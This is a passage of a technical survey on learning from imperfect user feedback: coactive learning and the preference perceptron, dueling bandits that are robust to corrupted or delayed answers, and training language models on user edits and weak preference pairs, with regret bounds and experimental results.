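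Accidental clicks probably do not behave like this. A better ranking leaves less to improve, but an accidental click can do as much damage as before. If 10% of users lower the usefulness by 0.05 and the rest close half of the gap, $\alpha$ is 0.45 and the average slack is 0.005. The floor is then about 0.011, however many people use the engine.

### A matching lower bound

No coactive learner can improve on the $1/\sqrt T$ rate in general. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove this with a sequence of $T$ queries, each of which depends on a feature that appears in no other query. The learner answers each query by showing one of two items, +1 or −1. The true weight on each feature favours the item the learner did not show and has size $1/\sqrt T$, so that $\|w_*\|=1$.

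The user always returns the best item, so $\alpha=1$ and there is no slack. But no correction helps with a later query, and the learner's regret is $2/\sqrt T$ in every round, which equals the perceptron's upper bound when $R=\|w_*\|=1$.

The construction needs a new feature in every round, and the 2015 paper left open whether a learner could do better with a fixed number of features. Later work shows that it can if the user always returns the best item. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) describes methods whose summed regret grows only as $n\ln T$ for $n$ features. These methods keep track of all the weights consistent with the feedback so far, so each round takes longer than the last. A table in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026) lists a Newton-type method with the same regret rate, whose computation per round does not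 grow with $T$.

The faster rate helps most when there are many rounds and few features. With ten features, $n\ln T$ is 92 after 10,000 rounds, compared with 100 for $\sqrt T$. After a million rounds, the figures are 138 and 1,000. These figures leave out constant factors, which could change the comparison. The rates also rely on optimal choices, which a user who returns slightly better pages does not supply.

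Coactive Learning also includes a second-order perceptron, which keeps a matrix of past updates and has an average regret of order $\log T/T$ for a class of curved loss functions. In simulations without noise, it did much better than a first-order learner for convex losses. With noisy feedback, the two performed almost equally on search data, but the second-order method kept some advantage on film data. Its extra computation can be wasted if errors in the feedback cause most of the regret. The regret bound for these curved losses also counts only positive slack, so unusually good corrections no longer cancel out bad ones.

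### How accurate are corrections from clicks?

To check whether clicks reveal better rankings, Shivaswamy and Joachims reanalysed a study in which 16 undergraduates used Google to answer ten questions each. Students often rephrased a query, so the researchers grouped each student's queries for a question into a chain. Chains averaged 2.2 queries and 1.8 clicks. The researchers then moved every result the student had clicked in a chain to the top of its first ranking. Five assessors ranked the results by relevance, and the researchers used their judgements to compute the DCG of the old and new rankings.

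The inferred ranking was better in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%. In most of the remaining 30%, the student had clicked only the top result or nothing, so the ranking did not change. A learner can detect and ignore these cases. Among the rankings whose DCG changed, about one in seven got worse, a flip rate of roughly 14%.

The feedback was also accurate when the original ranking was bad. A third of the students saw Google's top ten results in reverse order, and another third saw the first two results swapped. A bad ranking makes good pages harder to find but leaves more room for improvement.

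These results are encouraging, but they come from a small group of students working on set questions, half of which asked them to find a particular site. Ordinary users may click more carelessly, and such a study would not include shops that pay for clicks. The method also used results from rephrased queries, so a live engine would have to detect when two queries belong to the same search. Shivaswamy and Joachims cite work showing that software can do this accurately.

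### Simulations with search results and films

The Yahoo! learning-to-rank dataset contains search queries and pages with relevance grades from 0 to 4. The researchers used the best linear fit to these grades as the user's true weights. In the strict setting, a simulated user went down the list until she found five pages that would recover at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap if moved to the top. Average regret fell towards zero, as the theory predicts, and most of the drop came within tens or hundreds of rounds.

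Regret was higher at $\alpha=0.1$ than at $\alpha=1$, but by much less than the tenfold increase in the bound. One reason is that $\alpha$ is only a minimum, and the simulated user often found pages that improved by more than this minimum. The experiment therefore understates the harm from users who recover only a tenth of the gap.

In the noisy setting, the simulated user looked at the top 10 results and moved the five with the highest grades to the top. No linear model fits the grades exactly, so these corrections sometimes contradicted the true weights, and regret levelled off above zero. Letting the user look at 25 results instead of 10 made regret slightly higher, because she was then more likely to pick some whose grades were mistakenly high.

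The film experiments used a million MovieLens ratings by 6,040 people. Half of them supplied data for learning the films' features, and the other half served as simulated users with their own true weights. In the strict setting, the user returned the least useful film that still met the requirement for $\alpha$. Higher values of $\alpha$ now made regret fall much faster. In the noisy setting, the simulation rounded any missing ratings to whole numbers, and the user then chose a film with a slightly higher rating. Regret stayed higher than with strict feedback.

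The comparison method was a ranking SVM, which looks for weights that put the preferred item ahead by a margin across all past pairs.

| Data | Feedback | Perceptron compared with the ranking SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! search | Strict, $\alpha=0.5$ | Similar regret |
| Yahoo! search | Noisy | Significantly lower regret over most of the run |
| MovieLens | Strict, $\alpha=0.5$ | Much lower regret |
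| MovieLens | Noisy | Significantly lower regret over most of the run |

The perceptron was also much faster, taking about 20 minutes for one run on the search data, compared with about 20 hours for the SVM. The SVM was retrained only when its dataset had grown by 10%, because retraining after every round would have taken too long. It therefore often used slightly outdated weights, which may partly explain its higher regret.

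Updating the perceptron less often did little harm. Updating only once every $k$ rounds multiplies the second term of the bound by $\sqrt k$, but in simulations with $k$ up to 50 the loss was much smaller than that. Regret was also close to that with reliable corrections, after enough rounds, when the simulated users sometimes returned random items but still recovered half of the gap on average.

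None of these simulated users clicked by accident or preferred results just because they ranked at the top. In the noisy search runs, for example, the user inspected all ten results and then chose the five with the best grades. The perceptron's good performance there is little evidence of how it would handle careless clicks on a live search engine.

### Why accidental clicks can make the perceptron unstable

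Raman, Joachims and colleagues report in *Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* (2013) that coactive algorithms can be unstable and ineffective when feedback contains substantial bias and noise. A small example shows how this can happen to the perceptron. Suppose there are only two pages, A and B, and A is better. When A is ranked second, 40% of users click it and skip B. When B is ranked second, 10% of users click it and skip A, by accident or out of curiosity. Everyone else leaves the order unchanged.

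When a single weight decides the order, the perceptron swaps the pages after every click on the lower one. If A is on top, it takes ten users on average before someone clicks only B. The perceptron then puts B on top, and reversing that mistake takes 2.5 users on average. The wrong order is therefore on screen 20% of the time, however long the engine runs.

The perceptron shows only its current favourite and learns only from users who reject it. The 90% of users who leave A on top cause no update, so the weight in favour of A never becomes large enough to withstand a single stray click. The proof relies on this property, because updates that never agree with the current weights keep the weight vector short. But the same property prevents the learner from becoming more confident in a correct ranking.

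In this case, the average regret exactly equals the floor in the regret bound. With $\alpha=0.4$, the expected slack is zero when B is on top and 10% of the difference in usefulness between the two orders when A is on top. Since A is on top 80% of the time, the average slack is 8% of that difference. Dividing by $\alpha$ gives a floor of 20% of the difference, which is also the average regret.

The longer the list, the more a stray click can change the ranking. Moving the tenth result to the top because of one click also pushes down the nine results above it. Since queries share weights, the mistake can affect the rankings for other queries too.

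### Showing neighbouring results in both orders

*Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* proposes a learner that shows users slightly altered items. In a ranking, for example, it can randomly swap neighbouring results A and B, then compare what users do when A is above B with what they do when B is above A.

Suppose the engine shows page A above page B to 500 users, and B above A to another 500. When B is on top, 200 users click only A, and when A is on top, 50 users click only B. If the learner takes one step towards the clicked page for each of these clicks, A ends up 150 steps ahead. Another 1,000 users would roughly double that lead, and a single stray click could no longer reverse the learned order.

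These swaps show half of the users the worse order while the engine is testing the pair. If the engine swaps the pages for only 10% of users, 40 out of 1,000 click only A and 90 click only B, so the learner moves in the wrong direction. Inverse propensity weighting can correct this by dividing each click by the share of users who saw the order in which it was made, which gives $40/0.1=400$ for A and $90/0.9=100$ for B. But each click on A now counts ten times, so the estimate is noisier than with equal shares.

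Swapping two neighbouring results usually does little harm in a long list. Under the DCG formula, swapping the first two results changes each one's discount by 0.37, while swapping the ninth and tenth changes it by only 0.01. Even a swap at the top matters little if the two results are almost equally good.

The perceptron's proof also tolerates some perturbation. Let $\tilde y_t$ be the ranking that the user sees after the swaps. Its score under the current weights may be lower than that of $y_t$, so the middle term in the proof can now be positive, but only by as much as the swaps lowered the score. If that loss averages at most $\Omega$ per round, the regret of the displayed rankings satisfies

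$$\text{REG}_T\ \le\ \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t+\frac{\|w_*\|\sqrt{4R^2+2\Omega}}{\alpha\sqrt T}$$

With $R=\|w_*\|=\Omega=1$, $\alpha=1$ and no slack, perturbation raises the bound after 10,000 rounds from 0.020 to 0.024. But $\Omega$ is measured in the learner's own scores, and score differences can grow as it learns, so keeping $\Omega$ small requires making swaps rarer for pairs with very different scores. The inequality shows that perturbation can leave the bound only slightly higher, but not that perturbation lowers the slack.

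The perturbed learner in *Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* substantially outperformed existing methods on benchmark data and in a user study on a live search engine. The live study is the stronger evidence that perturbation helps, because the earlier simulations left out the kinds of click errors that make the perceptron unstable.

Other researchers have also used random swaps. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) randomly moves results from different ranks into the top position to help estimate how often users examine each rank. *BubbleRank* (Li, Kveton and colleagues, 2018) starts from an existing ranking and gradually exchanges less attractive results for more attractive ones below them. Starting from a good ranking limits how bad the results can be while the system learns. The BubbleRank experiments used a large set of real clicks.

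Swapping results can cancel out the advantage of being at the top, but not a bias that stays with a page wherever it is ranked. If users prefer the soft-drink shop because its title advertises a free toothbrush, they will click it in either position, and collecting more clicks will not correct the order.

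## Learning online when the system chooses both items

A coactive learner depends on users to find something better than the item it shows. In a dueling bandit, the system searches instead. Each round, it shows two items, records which one the user prefers, and uses that preference to choose later pairs. The word "bandit" comes from slot machines, whose players learn only about the machines they try.

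With $K$ items, a table of probabilities describes the users, and $P(i,j)$ is the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, measure regret by how far the best item $i^*$ would be ahead of the two items shown, $x_t$ and $y_t$:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac12\left[\left(P(i^*,x_t)-\tfrac12\right)+\left(P(i^*,y_t)-\tfrac12\right)\right]$$

If the best film would beat the two films shown 60% and 70% of the time, that round's regret is 0.15. When there is a single best item, a round has zero regret only if the system shows that item against itself. The system learns nothing from such a round, so every useful comparison adds regret. Regret is summed over rounds here and in the rest of this section, unless stated otherwise.

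### Random mistakes and corrupted answers

Suppose the best of ten films beats each of the others 60% of the time, and the other nine are equally good. The model accounts for both the 40% of answers that go against the best film and random flips. As in a fixed dataset, random flips shrink every lead but don't change which film is best.

For this example, the guarantee for Saha and Gaillard's algorithm, Versatile-DB, limits regret to about 6,100 over a million rounds. When 20% of preferences are flipped at random, the limit rises to about 17,000, again an increase by a factor close to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. The algorithm doesn't need the flip rate as an input.

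Corruption means that someone changes answers in a way the table does not describe. The adversary may see the pair and the user's true answer before deciding whether to change it. The corruption budget $C$ limits the total number of changes. If the best film wins 60% of its comparisons, an adversary can make it look no better than the rest by turning one in six of those wins into losses, which changes only 10% of the answers about that film. Flipping 10% of the answers at random would leave it winning 58% of the time.

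A careless user's mistakes can also count towards $C$, but this handles random mistakes poorly. At a flip rate of 20%, a million rounds contain about 200,000 wrong answers. The Saha and Gaillard bound for corrupted answers then adds $2C$, or at least 400,000, while a learner that never showed the best film would have a regret of only 100,000. Their $C$ is even larger than the number of wrong answers, because it counts changes to every possible comparison with the best item, including pairs that nobody saw.

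In their simulations with 20% and 40% of answers flipped, all the algorithms did worse than with clean answers, and Versatile-DB did best. The flips were random, so the results are weak evidence of how the algorithms would do against an adversary who chooses which answers to change.

### What "best" means when preferences are cyclic

A Condorcet winner is an item that beats every other item more than half of the time. There may not be one. Suppose film 1 beats film 2 in 90% of comparisons, film 2 beats film 3 in 60%, and film 3 beats film 1 in 60%. Each film loses to another more than half of the time, so none is a Condorcet winner.

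The Borda winner is the item with the highest Borda score, which is its chance of beating an opponent drawn at random from the other items. A Borda winner always exists, although there may be a tie. Here the scores are 65% for film 1, 35% for film 2 and 50% for film 3, so film 1 wins.

The two definitions can also disagree. If film 3 beat film 2 in 60% of comparisons instead of losing, it would be the Condorcet winner, but its Borda score of 60% would be lower than film 1's 65%. Film 1 would lead on Borda score because it beats film 2 so often, and removing film 2 would make film 3 the winner under both definitions.

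Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026) note in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* that MSLR-WEB10k, a standard web-search dataset, has no Condorcet winner. Versatile-DB's guarantee against corruption assumes that one exists, so it does not apply to this dataset. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a Condorcet winner does exist, because the item with the highest score wins by both definitions.

### Limiting the influence of each answer

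A catalogue may hold too many items to compare one by one, and the best item may depend on the query. In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, Di, He and Gu (2024) therefore assume, as in coactive learning, that the usefulness of item $a$ in context $x$ is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $w_*\cdot\phi(x,a)$. Their algorithm, RCDB, gives less weight to answers about unfamiliar kinds of pairs.

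Let $\Delta_t$ be the difference between the features of the two items shown in round $t$. RCDB measures how unfamiliar the pair is by

$$u_t=\sqrt{\Delta_t^\top V_t^{-1}\Delta_t},\qquad V_t=\lambda I+\kappa\sum_{i<t}v_i\,\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top$$

The matrix $V_t$ adds up the feature differences in past pairs, so $u_t$ is large when the new pair differs in a way that few past pairs did. The constant $\lambda$ keeps the matrix invertible, and $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns differences in usefulness into win probabilities. The answer then gets the weight

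$$v_t=\min\left(1,\frac{h}{u_t}\right)$$

where $h$ is a fixed threshold. Each round has three steps:

1. Estimate the feature weights $w$ by solving $\lambda w+\sum_{i<t} v_i\left(\sigma(w\cdot\Delta_i)-o_i\right)\Delta_i=0$, where $o_i$ is 1 if the first item won and 0 if it lost.
2. Show the pair with the highest total estimated usefulness plus a bonus proportional to how unfamiliar the pair is.
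3. Record the answer with its weight $v_t$.

Changing one answer changes $o_i$ by 1, which moves the sum in the first step by $v_i\Delta_i$. On the same scale as $u_i$, the size of this move is at most $v_iu_i$, which the weight keeps at or below $h$. Together, the $C$ changed answers can therefore move the sum by at most $hC$.

Di and colleagues set $h$ to about $\sqrt d/C$, up to a factor that depends on $\kappa$. With 25 features and a budget of 50 changed answers, $h$ is 0.1. An answer with $u_t=1$ gets a weight of 0.1, one with $u_t=0.2$ gets 0.5, and one with $u_t$ below 0.1 gets full weight. The 50 changed answers can then move the sum by at most 5, which equals $\sqrt d$ and is about as much as ordinary randomness moves it.

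RCDB gives less weight to all answers about unfamiliar pairs, including honest ones, because it does not detect which answers are false. It therefore learns more slowly about new kinds of items. The weight of each answer depends only on the features of the pairs shown up to that point, so an adversary cannot manipulate the weights by changing an answer.

### How many changed answers are too many

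With high probability, RCDB's regret is at most of order

$$\frac{d\sqrt T+dC}{\kappa}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Regret here is the sum of both items' shortfalls in usefulness. The table leaves out $\kappa$, constants and logarithms, and assumes ten features.

| Changed answers | Bound after 1 million rounds | Per round | Per round after 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C=0$ | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
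| $C=\sqrt T$ | 20,000 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| $C=0.01\,T$ | 110,000 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| $C=0.1\,T$ | 1,010,000 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

Changing $\sqrt T$ answers only doubles the bound, and the average regret still shrinks towards zero. If a fixed share of the answers is changed, the average regret levels off at $d$ times that share.

No algorithm can avoid this floor in general. Di and colleagues prove that, whenever $T$ is at least both $dC$ and $4d^2/25$, every algorithm has regret of order $(d\sqrt T+dC)/\kappa$ on some problem. With ten features, the proof covers corrupted shares of up to 10%. A larger budget cannot make the problem easier, since the adversary need not use all of it.

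RCDB also requires the value of $C$. An engineer who doesn't know it must choose a tolerance $\bar C$, which replaces $C$ in the bound. If $C$ is higher than $\bar C$, the guarantee no longer holds. Setting $\bar C=\sqrt T$ leaves the order of the regret unchanged in $T$, but over a million rounds it allows for only 1,000 changed answers, or 0.1%. Di and colleagues cite a proof that, if the adversary sees each pair before acting, no algorithm can combine near-optimal regret on clean answers with protection against much more corruption than this.

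The factor $1/\kappa$ can also be very large. For the logistic curve, it is about 9.5 if usefulness lies between −1 and 1, but about 22,000 if it lies between −5 and 5. A second version of RCDB removes this factor from the $\sqrt T$ term, but the factor remains in the term for changed answers because an adversary can wait for pairs with a nearly certain winner, where the curve is flattest. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the improvement in the $\sqrt T$ term to usefulness functions that are not weighted sums, but only when no answers are changed.

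### When the preferences themselves keep changing

Preferences may also shift from round to round with no limit on the total change, as when viewers want different films in the morning and at night. In *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020) let an adversary choose a new preference table every round. They measure regret against the single item with the highest total Borda score, and prove that the best achievable regret is of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors.

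With ten items and a million rounds, this is about 21,500. Versatile-DB's bound for arbitrary preferences is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, or about 3,200, but it applies to an easier measure, which is based on how often a fixed item would have beaten the items shown. The learner's own comparisons provide direct evidence of this. A Borda score also depends on how an item does against opponents that the system would otherwise avoid showing.

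Suppose two good films tie with each other, but one beats the weak films 90% of the time and the other 80%. Only comparisons with weak films can separate them, and each such comparison adds substantial regret. After $N$ of these comparisons, the scores of the $K$ films are uncertain by about $\sqrt{K/N}$, which can add about $T\sqrt{K/N}$ regret over the rest of the $T$ rounds. The total regret, about $N+T\sqrt{K/N}$, is smallest when $N$ is of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

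This guarantee needs no corruption budget because it doesn't assume that the answers reflect a stable preference. For the same reason, it doesn't protect the users' original preferences. If an adversary supplies most of the answers, the learner is compared with whichever item those answers favour.

An algorithm from Akash and colleagues starts with a method that assumes stable preferences and switches permanently to a cautious one if the answers contradict that assumption. Its Borda regret grows only with powers of $\log T$ when preferences are stable and as $T^{2/3}$ when they are not.

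### Users who learn what they want

People may make fewer mistakes as they get to know a system. In *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024) model this by adding an error to the difference in usefulness that the user perceives between the two items. In round $t$, the error is at most a constant times $t^{\rho-1}$, for some $\rho$ between 0 and 1. With $\rho=0.5$ and a constant of 1, the largest possible error is 0.1 in round 100 and 0.01 in round 10,000.

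These errors are much milder than flipped answers. An error of 0.1 changes the chance of preferring one of two equally good items from 50% to 52.5%. But Cheng and colleagues prove that regret can be of order $d\max(\sqrt T,T^\rho)$ for any learner, even one that knows $\rho$. The total error is of order $T^\rho$, so this matches the dependence on $C$ in bounds for arbitrary corruption. Fading errors help because their total is smaller, but the proof shows no further benefit from their arriving early. The researchers treat this as only a hint because their model uses continuous items and curved usefulness functions.

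Their algorithm matches the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, by taking smaller steps when $\rho$ is high. If $\rho$ is unknown, smaller steps give more protection against errors but slow learning from clean answers. A setting that tolerates total errors up to nearly $T^{7/8}$ can have regret of order $T^{3/4}$ even with no errors, compared with $\sqrt T$ for the fastest setting. A lasting bias, such as a constant preference for long answers, corresponds to $\rho=1$, for which regret can grow in proportion to $T$.

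### Late answers and several labellers

Two results from 2026 extend the additive form of RCDB's bound. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) uses similar weights when answers may arrive late. A missing answer distorts the estimate much as a changed one does, so the same threshold can limit both. The regret is of order $d(\sqrt T+C+D)$, where $D$ is the average delay if delays are random, or the square root of the total delay if an adversary chooses them. In the adversarial case, a total delay of 10,000 rounds adds about as much to the bound as 100 changed answers. In simulations with 25 changed answers, the method had lower regret than RCDB, but it used the corruption and delay budgets to set its threshold.

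*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) considers $M$ labellers who all judge every pair. The learner chooses only one item in each pair, and a fixed reference policy supplies the other. Each labeller's win probabilities may differ from the correct ones by a total of at most $\omega$ over $T$ rounds. The regret is of order $\sqrt{T/M}+\omega$.

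With 10,000 rounds and an average deviation of one percentage point, $\omega$ is 100. Going from 4 labellers to 100 reduces the first term from 50 to 10 but leaves $\omega$ at 100. Shi and colleagues also show that pooling the labels without weights can produce regret of order $\omega\sqrt T$, which here would be 10,000, equal to the number of rounds.

### Comparing the guarantees with coactive learning

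Multiplying the coactive bound by $T$ turns its average regret into a sum and allows a comparison with RCDB.

| | Dueling (RCDB) | Coactive (preference perceptron) |
|---|---|---|
| Who explores | The system, by showing unfamiliar items | The user, by finding a better item |
| Bound on summed regret | Order $(d\sqrt T+dC)/\kappa$ | $\left(2R\|w_*\|\sqrt T+\sum\xi_t\right)/\alpha$ |
| Measure of error | Number of changed answers | Usefulness lost through poor corrections |
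| Settings the learner needs | $C$ or a tolerance, and $\kappa$ | None |

Both methods assume that usefulness is a weighted sum of features, and both bounds grow with $\sqrt T$ plus a term for total error. It therefore seems that either method can withstand a limited number of malicious responses, but that neither bound, averaged over rounds, shrinks to zero when such responses make up a fixed share.

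The sizes of the error terms are harder to compare. If usefulness lies between −1 and 1, a single response has a slack of at most 2, so $C$ malicious responses add at most $2C/\alpha$ to the coactive bound, or 4 per response when $\alpha=0.5$. For RCDB with ten features, $d/\kappa$ is about 95 before constants and logarithms. The smaller coactive figure does not show that coactive learning is more robust, because it assumes that every honest user closes at least half of the gap to the best item, while a dueling user only has to choose between two items.

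Dueling bandits handle random mistakes better than the perceptron does, because their average regret can still approach zero. Accidental clicks can make the perceptron show results in the wrong order 20% of the time, as in the earlier example with two pages.

The number of items, $K$, does not appear directly in either bound in the table, though RCDB may have to check every pair of items to choose one. The bounds are easiest to compare when each item has its own feature, so that nothing learned about one applies to another. If many items have usefulness near 1 or −1, $\|w_*\|$ is about $\sqrt K$ and the coactive bound is of order $\sqrt{KT}/\alpha$. Versatile-DB's worst-case bound grows with $K$ and $T$ in the same way. But if one item has usefulness 1 and all the others 0, $\|w_*\|$ is 1 and the coactive bound does not depend on $K$. The user has found the good item, whereas a dueling learner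 would still have to try the others.

That advantage depends on users being able to find or write something better. A person editing a draft often can, but a searcher who never scrolls to the fiftieth result will miss it even if it is better, whereas a dueling system could show it to her. Neither bound includes the user's effort, and rewriting a paragraph takes far longer than choosing between two, so the effect of effort has to be measured in experiments such as the language-model comparison in the next section.

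## Training language models on weak improvements and user edits

Many people edit a language model's drafts at work. An insurance adjuster who corrects a machine-written report before sending it also produces a preference pair, in which the corrected report is better than the draft. In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) train language models on such pairs using their algorithm CoRLL, which combines coactive learning with DPO.

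### From an edit to a training step

CoRLL repeats four steps:

1. Sample $k$ responses to a prompt from the current policy, and show the user the one with the highest implicit reward.
2. Let the user edit this draft, $y_t$, into an improved text, $\bar y_t$. If the user accepts the draft unchanged, the round produces no pair.
3. Store the pair, with $\bar y_t$ as the preferred response.
4. When enough pairs have accumulated, typically 64, take one DPO step on them.

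Suppose a model's draft dates the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1991 and is padded to three paragraphs, and the user corrects the year but leaves the padding. A model trained to imitate the edited text would also learn the padding. If the draft and the edited version are used as a preference pair instead, both contain the padding, so it largely cancels out of the margin between them and the training step acts mainly on the year.

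### A regret bound for any pairwise learner

The earlier bound for coactive learning covers only the linear perceptron. Tucker and colleagues extend it to any learner that scores items with some function $h_t$ and shows the item with the highest score. They define the learner's loss in a round as the true improvement, $U(x_t,\bar y_t)-U(x_t,y_t)$, if $h_t$ ranks the draft at least as high as the edit, and as minus that amount otherwise. If $L_T$ is the sum of these losses, then

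$$\text{REG}_T\ \le\ \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t+\frac{L_T}{\alpha T}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the possible improvement that users recover and $\xi_t$ is the slack. The proof has two steps. By the definition of slack, the regret in each round is at most the improvement plus the slack, divided by $\alpha$. And because the draft has the highest score, $h_t$ never ranks the edit above it, so each round's loss equals the improvement. For the perceptron, $L_T$ is at most $2R\|w_*\|\sqrt T$, which gives the earlier bound.

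But this means $L_T$ is just the total improvement that users make, so the theorem guarantees low regret only if something else keeps that total small. The perceptron's proof shows that the total stays small for linear scores. Tucker and colleagues have no such proof for a neural network trained with DPO, and do not expect a similar closed-form bound. A network might fit every past pair and still make the same mistakes on new prompts. $L_T$ would then grow in proportion to $T$, and the bound on average regret would not shrink.

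The theorem also assumes that the learner shows its highest-scoring text, but no language model can search through all possible texts, so CoRLL picks the best of $k$ samples. If the edit scores higher than the draft, the loss in that round changes sign and the proof no longer works. Tucker and colleagues reply that the model learns little from such an edit because it already scores the edit higher. That is true, but the user still saw the worse text. In their large experiments $k$ was 1, so the draft was one random sample.

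### Experiments with simulated editors

Human editors would have been too expensive, so the researchers simulated the user with an "expert" language model trained with DPO on each task's existing preference data. They treated the expert's implicit reward as the true usefulness of a text. The learner was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for summarising Reddit posts and a 13-billion-parameter one for helpful dialogue.

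The simulation produced improvements in two ways. In some runs the expert wrote five new responses, and the simulation returned the worst one that still beat the draft. In others the expert rewrote only the end of the draft, the last 5 or 10 tokens of a summary or the last 10 or 20 of a dialogue response. When the expert failed to improve on the draft, the clean runs discarded the attempt, while the noisy runs kept it and wrongly labelled it as better.

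Reward rose in every run, even when the expert rewrote only five tokens. As the drafts improved, the expert more often failed to improve them further, and the share of wrong labels rose above 35% on summaries and 45% on dialogue. For comparison, the researchers trained models on dueling feedback, in which the learner wrote both responses and the one with the higher expert reward was always labeled better. GPT-4 then compared each trained model with its starting point.

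| Feedback | Win rate on summaries | Win rate on dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Coactive, clean | 67.4% | 58.8% |
| Coactive, noisy | 67.3% | 58.9% |
| Dueling, clean | 56.0% | 54.4% |

Each of these win rates comes from 2,000 judgements on only 100 test prompts, so the standard error could be almost 5 percentage points. The gap between coactive and dueling feedback on dialogue could easily be chance, but the 11-point gap on summaries is better evidence. Noise also did some harm that the win rates do not show. In 92.4% of comparisons, GPT-4 judged the dialogue model trained without noise to be closer to the expert than the starting model was. For the model trained with noise, the figure was 87.5%.

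In smaller runs, the researchers varied the quality of the feedback. A model with 124 million parameters learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and the expert wrote 100 candidate improvements for each draft. The researchers set $\alpha$ to values from 0.1 to 1. The model learned at every value, and faster at higher ones, and even the weakest improvements were competitive with clean dueling feedback. These values overstate the true $\alpha$, because the best of 100 candidates is probably not the best possible review. In other runs, the researchers added wrong labels until their share levelled off at about 40%, and the model's reward on new reviews still rose.

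### Why the wrong labels did so little harm

A flip rate of 40% in a fixed dataset reduces the information in each label to 4% of its clean value. CoRLL's wrong labels were much less damaging, partly because a better writer had produced the preferred text. Suppose that every preferred text $\bar y$ is an ordinary sample from the expert $\pi_*$ and every rejected text is a sample from the learner $\pi$, whichever is actually better. At the start of training all margins are zero, and the average DPO step is

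$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left(\mathbb E_{\bar y\sim\pi_*}\nabla\log\pi(\bar y\mid x)-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right)=\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb E_{\bar y\sim\pi_*}\nabla\log\pi(\bar y\mid x)$$

The second average is zero because a model's probabilities always add up to 1. Only the step for imitating the expert remains, and it does not depend on the accuracy of the labels. Random flips would instead put the expert's text on the rejected side of 40% of pairs and shrink the step to a fifth of its size.

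Many of the wrong labels were also on pairs of nearly equal quality. When all five of the expert's responses were worse than the draft, the noisy runs used the best of the five. The small runs usually used the best of the worse candidates from a pool of 100, which was probably even closer in quality. Ranking two almost equal texts in the wrong order does little harm if the other pairs move the model in the right direction.

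The peak error rates of 35 to 45% may also come from different models than those in the table. The win rates come from the runs with five new responses, but error rates that high are easier to reach with rewritten endings. If the expert and the learner wrote equally well, a rewritten ending would be worse than the original half the time, while all five new responses would be worse than the draft only one time in six.

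The expert's writing also complicates the comparison with dueling feedback. A dueling learner's training data included only its own texts, while a coactive learner also got texts from an expert model already trained on the task's preference data. A fairer test would pair the learner's draft with an expert's text in both conditions, or add a model trained only to imitate the expert.

The comparison is based on the number of pairs, not the time users spend on them. If an edit takes five times as long as a choice, a paid labeller could supply five dueling pairs for the price of one edit. But an edit costs nothing extra if the user would have made it anyway. Such users may write worse than the simulated expert, and sometimes worse than the model, so it matters whether a model can learn from a preferred text that is no better than its own.

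### Learning from two weak texts

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that some preference pairs can improve a model beyond the quality of the preferred text, even when imitating that text would make the model worse or leave it no better. They hypothesize that the model learns from the difference, or delta, between the two texts.

The first test used a trait that could be counted, the number of bold section headings in a response. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters normally averaged 5.9. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, with almost every word turned into a heading. Training it to prefer two headings to three lowered the average to 1.1, while training it on pairs in which both responses had three headings left the average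 at 6.1.

A larger experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. The Tülu 3 set, the standard preference data for this model, contains responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o chose the best ones at a cost of about \$10,000. Geng and colleagues replaced these with responses from two Qwen models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and always labelled the larger model's response as better. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks.

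| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 45.8 |
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 57.5 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT before preference training | 57.2 |
| After DPO on the Qwen pairs | 63.4 |
| After DPO on the Tülu 3 preference data | 63.0 |

GPT-4o's choices differed from 19.5% of the size-based labels, but replacing those labels with its choices did not raise the average, which was 62.9. As with CoRLL, a moderate share of doubtful labels did little harm when the preferred texts came from the better writer.

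The results behind the average varied by benchmark. The larger Qwen model scored 63.1 on a mathematics benchmark where the Tülu model scored 31.2, so its texts were not weak in mathematics. About a third of the total gain came from AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, while scores for reading comprehension barely changed. Two small Llama models give a cleaner example of weaker models improving a stronger one. The larger of the two scored 75.7 on school mathematics problems, slightly below the Tülu model's 76.0, yet training on pairs of their texts raised the Tülu model's score to 81.5.

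### Why the difference can teach more than either text

Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple classifier. They represent a student, two teachers and the correct rule as vectors. A classifier is more accurate when the angle between its vector and the correct one, $\theta^*$, is smaller. An angle of 36° gives 80% accuracy, 54° gives 70%, and 72° gives 60%.

The student learns to prefer the labels of the 70% teacher, $\theta_c$, to those of the 60% teacher, $\theta_r$. On average, each training step moves the student in the direction

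$$v=\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

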